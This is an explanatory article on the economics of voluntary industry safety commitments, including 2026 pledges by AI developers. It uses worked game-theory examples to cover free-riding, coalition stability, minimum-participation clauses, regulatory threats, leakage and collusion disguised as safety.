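# Voluntary industry safety commitments: participation, free-riding and spillovers

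## What are voluntary safety commitments, and why does it matter who joins?

A voluntary safety commitment is a firm's public promise to meet a safety or governance standard that the law does not require. Makers of chemicals, textiles and paper have made such promises through their trade associations, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make them too. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that calls for each company to have internal controls on its advanced models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for oversight. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On 9 November Microsoft signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with nine other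 AI companies and six governments, but Google and Meta did not. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris call, going by the ten company names in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026).

A voluntary safety commitment applies only to the firms that accept it, whereas a statute binds every firm within its scope. How much good the commitment does depends on which firms join, whether they keep their word and how their competitors react.

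### Three forms of commitment

A firm can make a promise alone. For instance, it might give up revenue by announcing that it will not build a certain kind of facial recognition system because the system could undermine civil liberties. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts such lost sales among the costs of developing AI responsibly.

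Firms can also make an agreement among themselves, usually through a trade association that writes a code of practice and asks members to follow it. Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's association launched in 1989, is the best-known case. In a government programme, a public authority sets the terms and invites firms to join. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, mentions easier permits, preference in public procurement and lower fines as rewards that a state could offer firms that join.

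Some commitments fit more than one category. The White House accord is an agreement among firms, but a government brought them together. Governments signed the Paris call alongside companies and took on duties of their own, such as opening confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Lenox argues that a firm's reason to join an agreement, rather than make a promise on its own, depends on what customers, activists and regulators can see. Where they can measure each firm's record and compare it with its competitors', a careful firm can charge more for its products and a careless one attracts boycotts and lawsuits, so a firm can profit from a promise it makes alone. Where outsiders cannot tell firms apart, they put pressure on firms arbitrarily, often on the largest and most visible, and the whole industry suffers for the conduct of its worst member. After the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's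 plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the shares of other chemical companies fell as well. Lenox and his co-authors call this a reputation commons, in which firms share one reputation that any of them can damage but none can repair alone.

AI is probably closer to the second situation than the first. Askell and her co-authors point out that buyers cannot directly evaluate the safety of a complex machine-learning model, and that its developers may be over-confident about it. Better public data would change this. The United States already publishes the yearly toxic emissions of individual manufacturing plants, and Lenox sees that database as a way for the public to reward and punish individual firms without an industry agreement.

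### Who pays for safety and who benefits

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars for a possible brake fault. Car buyers have a reason to pay for good brakes. Pedestrians also benefit from them but pay the manufacturer nothing. A firm that cares only about its own profits will consider pedestrians' safety only to the extent that harming them leads to fines, damages or bad publicity, so it will tend to spend less on brakes than drivers and pedestrians together would want.

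A public good is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from enjoying it). Ocean fish stocks are non-excludable but rival, since a fish that one boat catches is gone for the next. Academic journals are non-rival but excludable, because the publisher can require a subscription. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and a low risk of world war as examples of public goods. They argue that an AI developer bears the cost of safety measures itself while much of the benefit goes to people it cannot charge, so markets supply too little safety.

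"Safety" covers several goods. A model that makes fewer errors for paying customers is largely an ordinary private good, and competition leads firms to supply much of it without any pledge. A method of testing models for dangerous abilities is non-rival, but its inventor can keep it secret. A lower chance of a disaster that would hurt the public and lead to heavy regulation of every developer is close to a true public good. Firms have a reason to wait for others to pay for this last kind of safety.

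### The two-firm game

An example with invented numbers shows how firms that would all prefer more safety can end up with less. Two firms, A and B, each choose whether to develop a product carefully or fast. Taking care costs a firm 6. It brings that firm 4, through fewer accidents and a better industry reputation, and brings the other firm 4 and the public 10. If neither firm takes care, everyone gets the baseline of 0.

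| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A: 2, B: 2, public: 20 | A: −2, B: 4, public: 10 |
| **A is fast** | A: 4, B: −2, public: 10 | A: 0, B: 0, public: 0 |

If B is careful, A earns 2 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A loses 2 by being careful and earns 0 by being fast. A therefore earns 2 more by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both firms choose to be fast and earn 0, although each would have earned 2 if both had been careful.

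The outcome in which both are fast is the only Nash equilibrium in this table, meaning the only outcome where no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. A game in which each player does better by defecting, but all do worse when all defect than when all cooperate, is a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues describe the same logic in an AI race. One company cuts its safety spending to move up the ranking, its competitors cut theirs to avoid falling behind, and the companies finish in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, with riskier systems.

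They also explain why the pharmaceutical industry has not raced to the bottom in this way, even though speed to market is valuable there too. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make firms pay for more of the harm they cause. The same thing happens in the table if a law charges each fast firm 3 in damages. When B is careful, A earns 2 by being careful and 1 by being fast. When B is fast, A loses 2 by being careful and 3 by being fast. Care is now the better choice in both cases, so the firms need no agreement.

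Whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma is an empirical question. Askell and colleagues assume that the company that comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, but they concede that this may be wrong, because late entrants can learn from the leader's research and often do better. To study a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this. A company whose staff and owners care about the effect on the public might be careful without any pledge.

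The public's column also matters because an industry's desire for an agreement, and its profit from one, are no evidence that the public gains. Welfare is the sum of gains and losses to everyone affected, not just the firms' profits. When both firms are careful, profits come to 4 and welfare to 24. Now suppose that "careful" meant "keeps prices high" and that each firm that did so cost its customers 10 instead of bringing the public 10. The firms would earn the same profits and want an agreement just as much, but welfare with both cooperating would be 4 minus 20, or −16. Price wars are also collective action problems for companies, as Askell and colleagues note, but the public mostly benefits from them, and antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing to avoid them.

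### Free-riding and shirking

A firm can take advantage of other firms' care by free-riding, which means staying outside the agreement and enjoying the benefits, or by shirking, which means joining and then not doing what the agreement requires. Lenox calls firms that shirk laggards. He also describes "loners", firms that stay outside but take care anyway because they are highly visible or have reasons of their own. A list of signatories is therefore an unreliable guide to which firms are careful, since it includes some that have changed nothing and omits some that take care.

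The game above can show why the two problems need different remedies. Suppose A is a careful member of an agreement and B is deciding what to do. Membership itself is worth, say, 1, because a member can point to it in court as evidence of diligence. B does best by shirking, since it earns 5 if it joins and does nothing, 4 if it stays out, and 3 if it joins and complies.

Inspecting members and expelling those who fail removes that option. If B is expelled, it gets 4, the same as if it had never joined. But 4 is still more than 3, so B stays out and free-rides instead of joining and shirking.

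B will join and comply only if membership is worth more than 2. Suppose it is worth 3, perhaps because a government buys only from members. B then earns 5 by complying and 4 by staying out. Without inspections, however, B would earn 7 by joining and doing nothing. The reward that stops B from free-riding outside the scheme also makes it more tempting to join without complying, so the scheme needs both the reward and inspections.

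Lenox reaches similar conclusions from evidence on real industries. He and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms. In at least one programme the more polluting firms tended to join, and in another the cleaner ones did. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who did not comply. Four programmes is a small sample, and Lenox himself presents the link with expulsion as speculation, but we would expect it from the arithmetic.

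Free-riders are harder to deal with because an association has no power over firms that never joined, and American antitrust law bars members from boycotting them. Members can try to keep the benefits for themselves, for example by persuading customers to treat membership as a sign of quality. They can also ask the government to impose the standard on everyone, but then it is no longer voluntary. Or the government can let members punish outsiders, though members might use this power to fix prices or shut out cheaper competitors.

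### Spillovers and leakage

A spillover is any benefit, harm or information that reaches outsiders because of what members do. For example, members' actions can damage outsiders' reputations as easily as improve them.

Companies that don't join an agreement can also benefit from the safety knowledge its signatories share. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), signatories of the Paris call agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a common public repository. Google and Meta could consult such a repository without signing. This is good for the public, since another company can learn of a useful test at no extra cost, but it is a weakness for the agreement because it gives companies one less reason to join.

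Members have more reason to worry about sharing commercially useful information. A detailed account of what a model can do, or of how its developer made it reliable, may help a competitor build a better product. Blomquist and colleagues observe that some safety work also advances what AI systems can do, so sharing the safety findings may also reveal some of the capability findings. A firm that expects this has a reason to stay out of an agreement, or to join and disclose little.

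Leakage is the share of members' reduction in a risky activity that outsiders replace by doing more of it. If members cancel ten risky projects and outsiders start four that they would not otherwise have started, leakage is 40 per cent and the industry runs six fewer projects. Even that may overstate the agreement's benefit, because the four new projects are at firms that never accepted its safeguards. Leakage matters most for promises to slow down or abstain. A promise to appoint an auditor does not directly reduce activity, so outsiders have something to replace only if the cost of the audit leads members to do less.

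### What to ask of a commitment

The first thing to check about an industry safety pledge is who joined, because its significance depends on the share of the risky activity that members carry out, not on how many members there are. The Paris call has more company signatures than the White House accord. But Google and Meta have not signed it, and neither have the American and Chinese governments, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* pointed out.

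The effect of a pledge is the difference between what its members do and what they would have done without it, but nobody can observe the latter. Comparing a firm's conduct before and after it signed is a poor substitute, since the whole industry may be improving for other reasons. Comparing members with similar outsiders over the same years is better, though firms that choose to join may differ from the start. Vague promises make either comparison harder, because a pledge that specifies no test leaves little to compare. The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

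Announcements of voluntary commitments leave out how firms that didn't sign respond. These firms may adopt the members' practices anyway, in which case the pledge has influenced more than its members. They may carry on as before. Or they may take on business that cautious members turn down, in which case some of the risk has moved to them rather than gone away.

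## How many firms join when each is free to stay out?

Economists study this question with a two-stage game. In the first stage, each firm decides whether to join the agreement. In the second, the members together choose the safety effort that maximizes their combined profit, while each outsider maximizes its own. Because firms can predict the outcome of the second stage, each decides whether to join by comparing its profit as a member with its profit as an outsider, taking the other firms' membership as given.

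A coalition is stable if no member would earn more by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would earn more by joining (external stability). Let M(k) be each member's profit when the coalition has k members, and O(k) each outsider's profit. Internal stability requires that M(k) be at least O(k − 1), because a member that leaves becomes an outsider to a coalition of k − 1 members. External stability requires that O(k) be at least M(k + 1). Outsiders may earn more than members even when the coalition is stable, since a member that left would earn O(k − 1), not O(k).

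### From cartels to pollution treaties

These two tests come from research on price-fixing. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studies an industry in which some firms form a cartel that sets the price and the rest sell as much as they like at that price. The outsiders earn more because only the cartel has to hold back output to keep the price up. In 1950, the economist George Stigler had noticed the same difficulty with mergers, writing that a merger's promoter can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

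D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a stable cartel. Their proof starts with a cartel of one firm, which loses nothing by belonging, and adds firms one at a time as long as the next would gain by joining. A firm that gained by joining would lose by leaving, so the cartel is stable once the next firm would not gain or no firms are left to add. In their numerical example, the stable cartel has three members in any industry of four firms or more. With ten firms, those three raise the price by only about 2 per cent.

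Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1991) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applied the idea to pollution treaties. A country that cuts its emissions, like a cartel member that cuts its output, bears the whole cost of the cut and shares the gain with outsiders. A pollution treaty that holds together benefits the public, unlike a cartel, which harms it.

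The UN Food and Agriculture Organization published a worked example by Barrett with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that one country removes benefits all ten equally, and the cost of removal rises with the square of the amount. Without a treaty, each country removes 40 units, and their combined net benefit is 38,000. The stable treaty has three members, which remove 120 units each while the other seven stay at 40, and the combined net benefit rises to 57,200. If all ten joined, they would remove 400 units each, and the combined net benefit would be 200,000. The stable treaty secures about 12 per cent of the possible gain over having no treaty.

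When Barrett changed the formulas for costs and benefits, the stable number of participating countries ranged from none to all, so the answer is not always three.

### Six firms and a safety standard

Suppose an industry has six identical firms. Complying with a safety standard costs a firm 10 and brings a benefit of 4 to every firm, itself included. Each firm that complies therefore creates a total benefit of 24 but receives only 4 of it.

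| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | All six firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 42 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 56 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 6 | 14 | – | 84 |

If a coalition of two complied, each member would receive 8 and pay 10, so the two agree to do nothing. In a coalition of three, each member would receive 12 and pay 10, so all three comply and gain 2 each.

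If one of the three leaves, the other two stop complying and the firm that left earns 0 instead of 2. A fourth firm that joined would receive 16 and pay 10, leaving it with 6 instead of the 12 it earns outside. So no firm leaves or joins, and the industry earns 42 when it could have earned 84. These totals leave out the effect on the public.

A coalition of six fails the first test. Each member earns 14, but a firm that left would earn 20, because the other five would still find it worthwhile to comply.

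The coalition of three holds only because two firms would actually stop being careful if the third left. If all three had promised unconditionally and meant it, one could leave and earn 8 instead of 2. In this game, a firm that promises to be careful whatever its competitors do gives them no reason to join it.

Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) gives the general rule for games of this form. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of complying divided by the benefit to each player. Here 10 divided by 4 is 2.5, so three firms join. The rule assumes that a player joins whenever joining leaves it no worse off. Without that assumption, a coalition with no members would also be stable, because a firm acting alone would earn 0 whether or not it joined.

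The arithmetic does not determine which three firms join, and each would rather be one of those that stay out. Barrett compares this to the game of chicken. If the firms announce their decisions in turn, the first three decline and the last three join, because no other firms are left to do so. Firms therefore have a reason to refuse early and publicly. When players differ, those with the most to gain are more likely to join, as the FAO notes, but there may then be more than one stable coalition.

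### When the benefit needs every firm

Now suppose that the benefit of 24 per firm arrives only if all six comply. An industry might be in this position if an accident at any firm would ruin every firm's reputation. When the other five comply, the sixth earns 14 by complying and 0 by refusing, so it complies. When none of the others comply, a firm that complies loses 10, so it refuses. Full participation and no participation are both equilibria.

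No firm can free-ride here, because none benefits until all have contributed. Firms may still fail to act if they doubt one another. A firm that must commit first will do so only if it thinks the chance that all five others will comply is above 10/24, or about 42 per cent. If it assumes that the five decide independently and are equally likely to comply, it must think each is at least about 84 per cent likely to do so. With twenty firms and the same payoffs, that threshold rises to above 95 per cent.

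Most safety problems probably lie between the two examples. If five of six firms are careful, an industry-wide disaster is less likely, but the sixth can still cause one. The sixth firm therefore benefits from the others' care but can still be hurt by its own carelessness.

### Minimum-participation clauses

An agreement with a minimum-participation clause takes effect only once a stated number of firms has joined. In the first example, each complying firm brings every firm 4. Suppose the clause requires six firms. A firm that refuses to sign earns 0, because the agreement never starts. A firm that signs earns 14 if the other five sign and 0 if they don't, so signing is never the worse choice. The clause also helps when the benefit depends on every firm complying, because no firm risks paying 10 on its own.

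A problem arises if five firms sign and the sixth refuses. If the five respect the clause, all six firms earn 0. If they drop it and go ahead, they earn 10 each and the holdout earns 20, so a firm that expects them to go ahead will hold out. The only threshold in this example that signatories would not want to abandon is three, because two firms would not want to comply even without the clause.

Barrett assumes "collective rationality", meaning that members will not carry out a threat they would all rather drop. The clause then does little to change what firms do, though it can help them find the stable coalition. He observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require, and concludes that in most cases the clause may coordinate countries rather than deter free-riders.

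In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) asked why countries that know they will be tempted to free-ride agree to bind themselves with a minimum participation clause. They modelled the participation threshold as an outcome of the game and found that, at equilibrium, a binding threshold sustains a coalition of some of the countries. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), which reports a set of economic experiments, notes that almost all international environmental treaties contain such a clause but little is known about how well it works.

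Unlike countries, firms can sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it, where the law allows them to cooperate. That would deal with a member that broke the contract, but the clause in the case above would still fail, because all five signatories would want to rewrite the contract and no court would stop them.

### Acting under a threat of regulation

A government can give an industry a reason to act by threatening to impose a rule if it does not. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models agreements that polluters accept because the alternative is legislation. It focuses on a single firm, so free-riding does not arise. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) extends the analysis to an industry in which every firm escapes the rule if the target is met, no matter which firms meet it. German energy companies made voluntary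 agreements under the threat of a carbon tax, and Norwegian firms did so under the threat of a packaging tax.

Suppose six firms must cut their emissions by a total of 12 units, and cutting q units costs a firm q²/2. If they miss the target, the government imposes a tax that costs each firm 9, made up of 2 for the two units the tax leads it to cut and 7 in tax on its remaining emissions.

Two members would each have to cut 6 units at a cost of 18, so they would rather miss the target and lose 9 each. Three members would each cut 4 units at a cost of 8, which is slightly better than losing 9. If one of the three left, the industry would miss the target and that firm would lose 9 instead of 8. A fourth firm would not join, because it would spend 4.5 inside the coalition and nothing outside. The stable coalition again has three members, and they meet the target at a total cost of 24. If all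 six firms shared the work, each would cut 2 units at a cost of 2, for a total of 12. The total is lower with six because each further unit costs a firm more than the one before.

There is a second equilibrium in which no firm joins, because a firm acting alone would have to spend 72 to avoid losing 9. Every firm does better when three join than when none do, so Dawson and Segerson think it reasonable to expect three to join.

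The voluntary agreement is better than the tax for the industry but worse for society. The firms spend 24 under the agreement instead of losing 54 under the tax. But 42 of that 54 is tax revenue, which the government can spend on something else, so the tax would use up only 12 in real resources. Dawson and Segerson prove the general result that the voluntary agreement leaves industry profits higher than the tax does and, unless every firm joins, meets the target at a higher cost to society. A regulator in their model would always choose the tax. They add that the model leaves out some advantages of voluntary agreements, such as weaker political resistance, and some defects of taxes, such as emissions that the tax cannot reach.

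With a harsher penalty, fewer firms need to join. If missing the target cost each firm 20, two members would do all the work, at a total cost of 36. If it cost each firm only 3, five would have to join. Doubt about whether the government will act has the same effect as a smaller penalty. A one-in-three chance of losing 9 is an average loss of 3, so five members are again needed. A one-in-five chance is an average loss of 1.8, which is less than the 2 each firm would spend even if all six shared the work, so no agreement forms.

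Dawson and Segerson also consider a threat without a tax, such as an order that each firm cut 2 units. The agreement is then as good as the order only if all six firms join, so they all do, but the agreement saves them nothing.

In these examples the threat is fixed. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, lets both the content of the threatened law and its chance of passing depend on what happens in the model. This matters because firms can lobby against a law, or sign an agreement to forestall it, which can leave society worse off.

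Members may also shirk. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007) point out in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* that even a voluntary agreement needs enforcement, which costs money. If inspections cost each member more than 1 in the example above, an agreement among three members would no longer be worthwhile, and a fourth would have to join.

Dawson and Segerson quote a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms when a trade association handled the agreement. The agency thought these firms' absence might not affect the environment much but could endanger the agreement.

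### Breadth against depth

Barrett's rule has a discouraging consequence, which appears in the six-firm example when the cost of complying stays at 10 and only the benefit that each complying firm brings to every firm changes.

| Benefit to each firm | Stable number of members | Total for the stable coalition | Total if all six comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 6 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 42 | 84 |
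| 9 | 2 | 88 | 264 |

All six firms join when they have the least to gain. With a benefit of 1.9, five firms would not find it worthwhile to continue without the sixth, so a firm that left would lose the benefit of the others' participation. With a benefit of 9, even two firms will continue, so the other four can stay out without ending the commitment. In one of Barrett's own examples, 150 countries can all remain in an agreement when complying costs a country 149 and brings each of them 1, which leaves each country better off by exactly 1.

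The finding is about the share of the possible gain that an agreement achieves. In absolute terms, the two-member coalition in the table achieves ten times as much as the six-member one. Its two members achieve a third of the gain from full compliance because they make up a third of the firms. In an industry of 200 firms, they would achieve 1 per cent.

Treaties offer some support. The International Plant Protection Convention had 81 signatories, and the FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* judged it weaker than regional agreements on the same subject. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, looks like a counterexample, since nearly every country belongs and the chemicals are disappearing. Barrett's explanation is that industrial countries gained so much from a ban, relative to its cost, that each would have wanted one even if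 no other country acted. The treaty still had to attract poorer countries. It also had to keep production from moving to countries that had not joined, which it did by restricting trade with them.

If every firm in an industry signs a safety pledge and keeps it, that is weak evidence of success, because the pledge may require only what the firms were going to do anyway. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries mostly keep their treaties because the treaties ask for little. Others, notably Chayes and Chayes, attributed compliance to a norm that countries should keep their word. Barrett assumed that this norm makes every signatory comply, and still found that few countries would join an agreement worth having.

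The result depends on several assumptions. Barrett's players are identical, see one another's actions, and receive the benefit whether or not they belong. They also decide one at a time, expecting the remaining members to do whatever then suits them best. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, reports that small coalitions with only marginal benefits appear across a large set of formulas for costs and benefits, so Barrett's use of a linear formula probably doesn't explain the result. The other assumptions are more open to challenge.

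Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the small-coalition view with a more optimistic one from cooperative game theory, in which everyone can belong to a stable agreement. Stability depends largely on what the remaining members do after one leaves. In the original six-firm example, a firm that left would earn 0 instead of 14 if the other five then dropped their commitments, so it would stay. Barrett would object that the five earn 10 each by keeping their commitments, so few firms would believe that they would drop them.

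Repeating the game does not remove this objection. If players vow never to cooperate again after one defection, any number of them can sustain full cooperation, provided they care enough about the future. But after a defection they would all prefer to start again, so the vow is hard to believe. The FAO text allowed only punishments that players would not want to renegotiate. Under that restriction, the largest group that could cooperate fully rose from 67 countries to 102 as a relative measure of the gains fell from 0.49 to 0.21.

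Members can also pay outsiders to join. A fourth firm in the original example loses 6 by joining, while the first three gain 4 each, so they can cover its loss and keep half of their gain. But each of the original three would then earn 4 and could earn 12 by leaving. In the 1993 version of their paper, Carraro and Siniscalco likewise conclude that transfers between countries can enlarge a coalition, even to include everyone, but only with some form of commitment.

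A reward that only members receive avoids that problem, as it did in the two-firm game. Here a reward worth more than 6, the cost of complying minus the firm's own benefit from it, would bring in all six firms and keep them there. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, discuss creating such a reward by tying the agreement to a second issue that matters to the participants. They also warn that leakage strengthens the temptation to stay out. Penalties on outsiders work the same way, but Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that countries would regard severe trade restrictions as credible or legitimate. He recommends breaking the climate problem into separate, linked agreements.

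The assumption that players are identical matters most when a few firms do most of the risky work. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest greenhouse gas emitters, because emissions would fall even if the talks produced two or three competing treaties. In a concentrated industry, a coalition of just three firms might cover most of the risk.

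## Can a voluntary agreement leave society worse off?

An agreement can lower welfare even if every member keeps its promise. It may take the place of a better law, shift a risky activity to more dangerous firms, help members raise their prices, or let a supplier do less because its customers have promised to do more.

### Forestalling a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes a 1995 newspaper report that six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives to head off legal restrictions. Whether the public gains from a pledge like this depends on how likely the restrictions were to pass and how much more they would have achieved.

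Suppose a pledge brings society a net benefit of 38 but removes any chance of a law that would bring 90. If the law had a chance p of passing, it was worth 90p on average. The pledge therefore lowers welfare on average when p is above 38/90, or about 42 per cent. At 60 per cent, for example, society gives up an average benefit of 54 in return for 38.

If campaigning for the law costs 10 whether or not it succeeds, the threshold rises, and the pledge does harm only if p exceeds 53 per cent. The pledge also does less damage if it makes the law less likely rather than preventing it. Suppose it cuts the chance from 60 to 30 per cent, and the law would replace the pledge if it passed. The expected value to society is then 53.6 with the pledge and 54 without it.

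Maxwell and colleagues argue that forestalling a law can benefit everyone. In their model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut, and they cannot reverse the decision. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organizing a campaign for a stricter rule. If they organize, both sides lobby and the government sets the rule. To prevent a campaign, firms must cut enough pollution that consumers would gain nothing by starting one.

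The early cut benefits consumers even if they go on to campaign, because they end up with less pollution and spend less on lobbying than if the firms had done nothing. To prevent a campaign, the firms have to leave consumers at least as well off as they would be if they campaigned after the cut. The firms also gain, since they would not have made the cut otherwise.

This argument assumes that one side's lobbying has little effect on how much the other side achieves with an extra dollar. Otherwise the early cut might weaken the consumers' threat to campaign. It also assumes that the people who would benefit from the law decide whether to accept the pledge. In the example with a 60 per cent chance, they would turn down 38 and campaign for the law unless the campaign cost more than 16. A harmful pledge is therefore more likely to succeed if legislators drop the bill on their own, if the public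 overestimates what the pledge will do, or if the people at risk have no say.

Even when both sides gain, the outcome may be far from ideal for society. Maxwell and colleagues find that lobbying produces less pollution control than would be best, partly because consumers are numerous and free-ride on one another's campaigning. Voluntary cuts can leave total pollution control even further from that level. They can also give a firm an excuse to refuse stricter practices. The paper cites a report that Union Carbide had used the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in this way.

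Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on 17 toxic chemicals whose release American law did not limit at the time. Releases fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. This supports the idea that firms act when they fear regulation, but it does not test whether the public was better off than it would have been under a law.

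### Programmes that governments sponsor

The prospect of a government programme can also weaken support for a law. *Self-regulation, taxation and public voluntary environmental agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2003) models a regulator who may propose a pollution tax that the legislature can reject. If the tax fails, the regulator can offer a voluntary programme that subsidizes firms to adopt cleaner technology. In practice, the subsidy often consists of technical advice and good publicity.

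Suppose the tax would cost an industry 50 and the later programme would be worth 10 to it. Defeating the tax is then worth 60 to the industry instead of 50, so it will spend more on lobbying. Lyon called this the "dark side" of such programmes in the magazine Regulation (2003). He added that firms have less reason to clean up early if they expect the government to help pay for it later.

The harm arises only if the tax had a real chance of passing. If it had none, even a modest programme may be an improvement. According to an earlier draft by Lyon and Maxwell (2000), the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in 1993, but an alliance of 1,400 lobby groups opposed it and the administration gave up by June. Later that year it announced subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. Because these came after the defeat, the episode does not show that the prospect of voluntary programmes helped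 to defeat the tax. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Lyon and Maxwell that the agency typically used voluntary programmes where it had no legal power to demand more.

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, show that the effect of a firm's early action depends on what the regulator can do next. In their model, the regulator cares about welfare and can put effort into making a law more likely to pass. If a firm has already cleaned up somewhat, the law would add less, so the regulator puts in less effort.

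To illustrate this with the earlier numbers, suppose that securing a chance p of the law takes the regulator 75p² in effort. If the firm does nothing, the regulator does best by aiming for a 60 per cent chance, and society's expected net benefit is 27 (54 minus 27 in effort). If the firm has made the pledge worth 38, the regulator aims for only about 35 per cent, but the expected net benefit rises to 47. The pledge cannot do harm here, because the regulator could have kept aiming for 60 per cent and the expected net benefit would still have been 42.

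Fleckinger and Glachant find the opposite if the regulator tries to negotiate an agreement before turning to the legislature. The firm's final cost then depends on the target it negotiates, so it will clean up early only if doing so gets it an easier target. Early action leads to an easier target because it makes the regulator less eager for a law, which weakens the threat that makes the firm negotiate. The easier target lowers welfare. This result disappears if the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is rather than how likely it is to pass.

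Lyon and Maxwell reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a firm's own action raises welfare and the government programme may lower it. Fleckinger and Glachant attribute the disagreement to differences in the order of events and the design of the programme. In their model the regulator bargains under the threat of a law, whereas in Lyon and Maxwell's it offers a subsidy after a law has failed. Neither model therefore supports a general conclusion about voluntary programmes.

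A government can reduce the danger by keeping the law in reserve, so that a pledge does not rule out legislation later. Dawson and Segerson's model includes such a threat, in the form of a tax, and Segerson and Wu (2006) study a similar one in *Nonpoint pollution control*.

### Leakage to more dangerous firms

Suppose the members of an agreement cut 10 units of a risky activity, each of which did harm of 1. Outsiders, who take fewer precautions, replace 6 of those units, and each replacement does harm of 2. Total activity falls by 4 units, but the harm rises from 10 to 12.

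Total harm rises when the leakage rate times the ratio of outsiders' harm per unit to members' harm per unit is greater than 1. Here the product is 0.6 times 2, or 1.2. If outsiders were as careful as members, harm would rise only if outsiders added more units than members cut.

A voluntary agreement is unlikely to leave society worse off in an ordinary market. When members cut back, the price rises, which leads outsiders to sell more and customers to buy less. Suppose members cut output by 10 units, and each increase of 1 in the price leads outsiders to sell 3 more units and customers to buy 2 fewer. The price then rises by 2, and outsiders replace 6 of the 10 units, a leakage rate of 60 per cent. Leakage reaches 100 per cent only if customers keep buying as much as before despite the higher price. So an agreement of this kind normally raises total harm only if outsiders are more dangerous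 than members.

Whether outsiders are more harmful than members depends on who joins. At least one of the trade-association programmes that Lenox studied tended to attract the more polluting firms. If members are the more dangerous firms and outsiders do half as much harm per unit, the same 60 per cent leakage reduces harm from 10 to 3.

An agreement can reduce harm and still lower welfare, because cutting back is expensive. If leakage in the original example were 40 per cent, harm would fall from 10 to 8. But if members lost 5 in profit and outsiders gained 2, total profit would fall by 3, leaving society worse off by 1 before counting the higher prices customers pay.

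A promise that makes the activity safer without reducing it avoids most of this. If members keep all 10 units but halve the harm from each, harm falls from 10 to 5.

### Collusion in the name of safety

Producing less of a dangerous product reduces the risk, but it is also how a cartel raises prices. Suppose an industry sells 100 units at a price of 10, and each unit costs 8 to make. The firms agree, on safety grounds, to sell no more than 80, and the price rises to 14.

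| | Before the limit | After the limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' profit | 200 | 480 | +280 |
| Buyers' gain from the product | 1,000 | 640 | −360 |
| Total, leaving out safety | 1,200 | 1,120 | −80 |

The buyers' figures assume that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Buyers lose 320 by paying 4 more for each of the 80 units they still buy, and another 40 by going without the other 20. The limit raises welfare only if each of those 20 units would have caused more than 4 of harm to other people. The firms gain 280 regardless of that harm, so they would favour the limit even if the product were harmless.

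A standard can also keep rivals out. If certification costs 50 a year, a firm that earns 200 can afford it but one that earns 30 cannot. Where customers insist on certification, the smaller firm has to close even if its product is just as safe. The larger firm can then take over the smaller firm's customers and perhaps charge them more.

Firms can use public rules in the same way. In Regulation, Lyon retells how producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States joined with environmentalists to influence clean-air legislation. The resulting law required every new coal-fired power plant to install equipment that removes sulphur from its exhaust, whatever coal it burned, so western producers of low-sulphur coal lost much of their advantage. A standard that limited emissions without specifying the equipment would have let power plants choose the cheaper way to comply.

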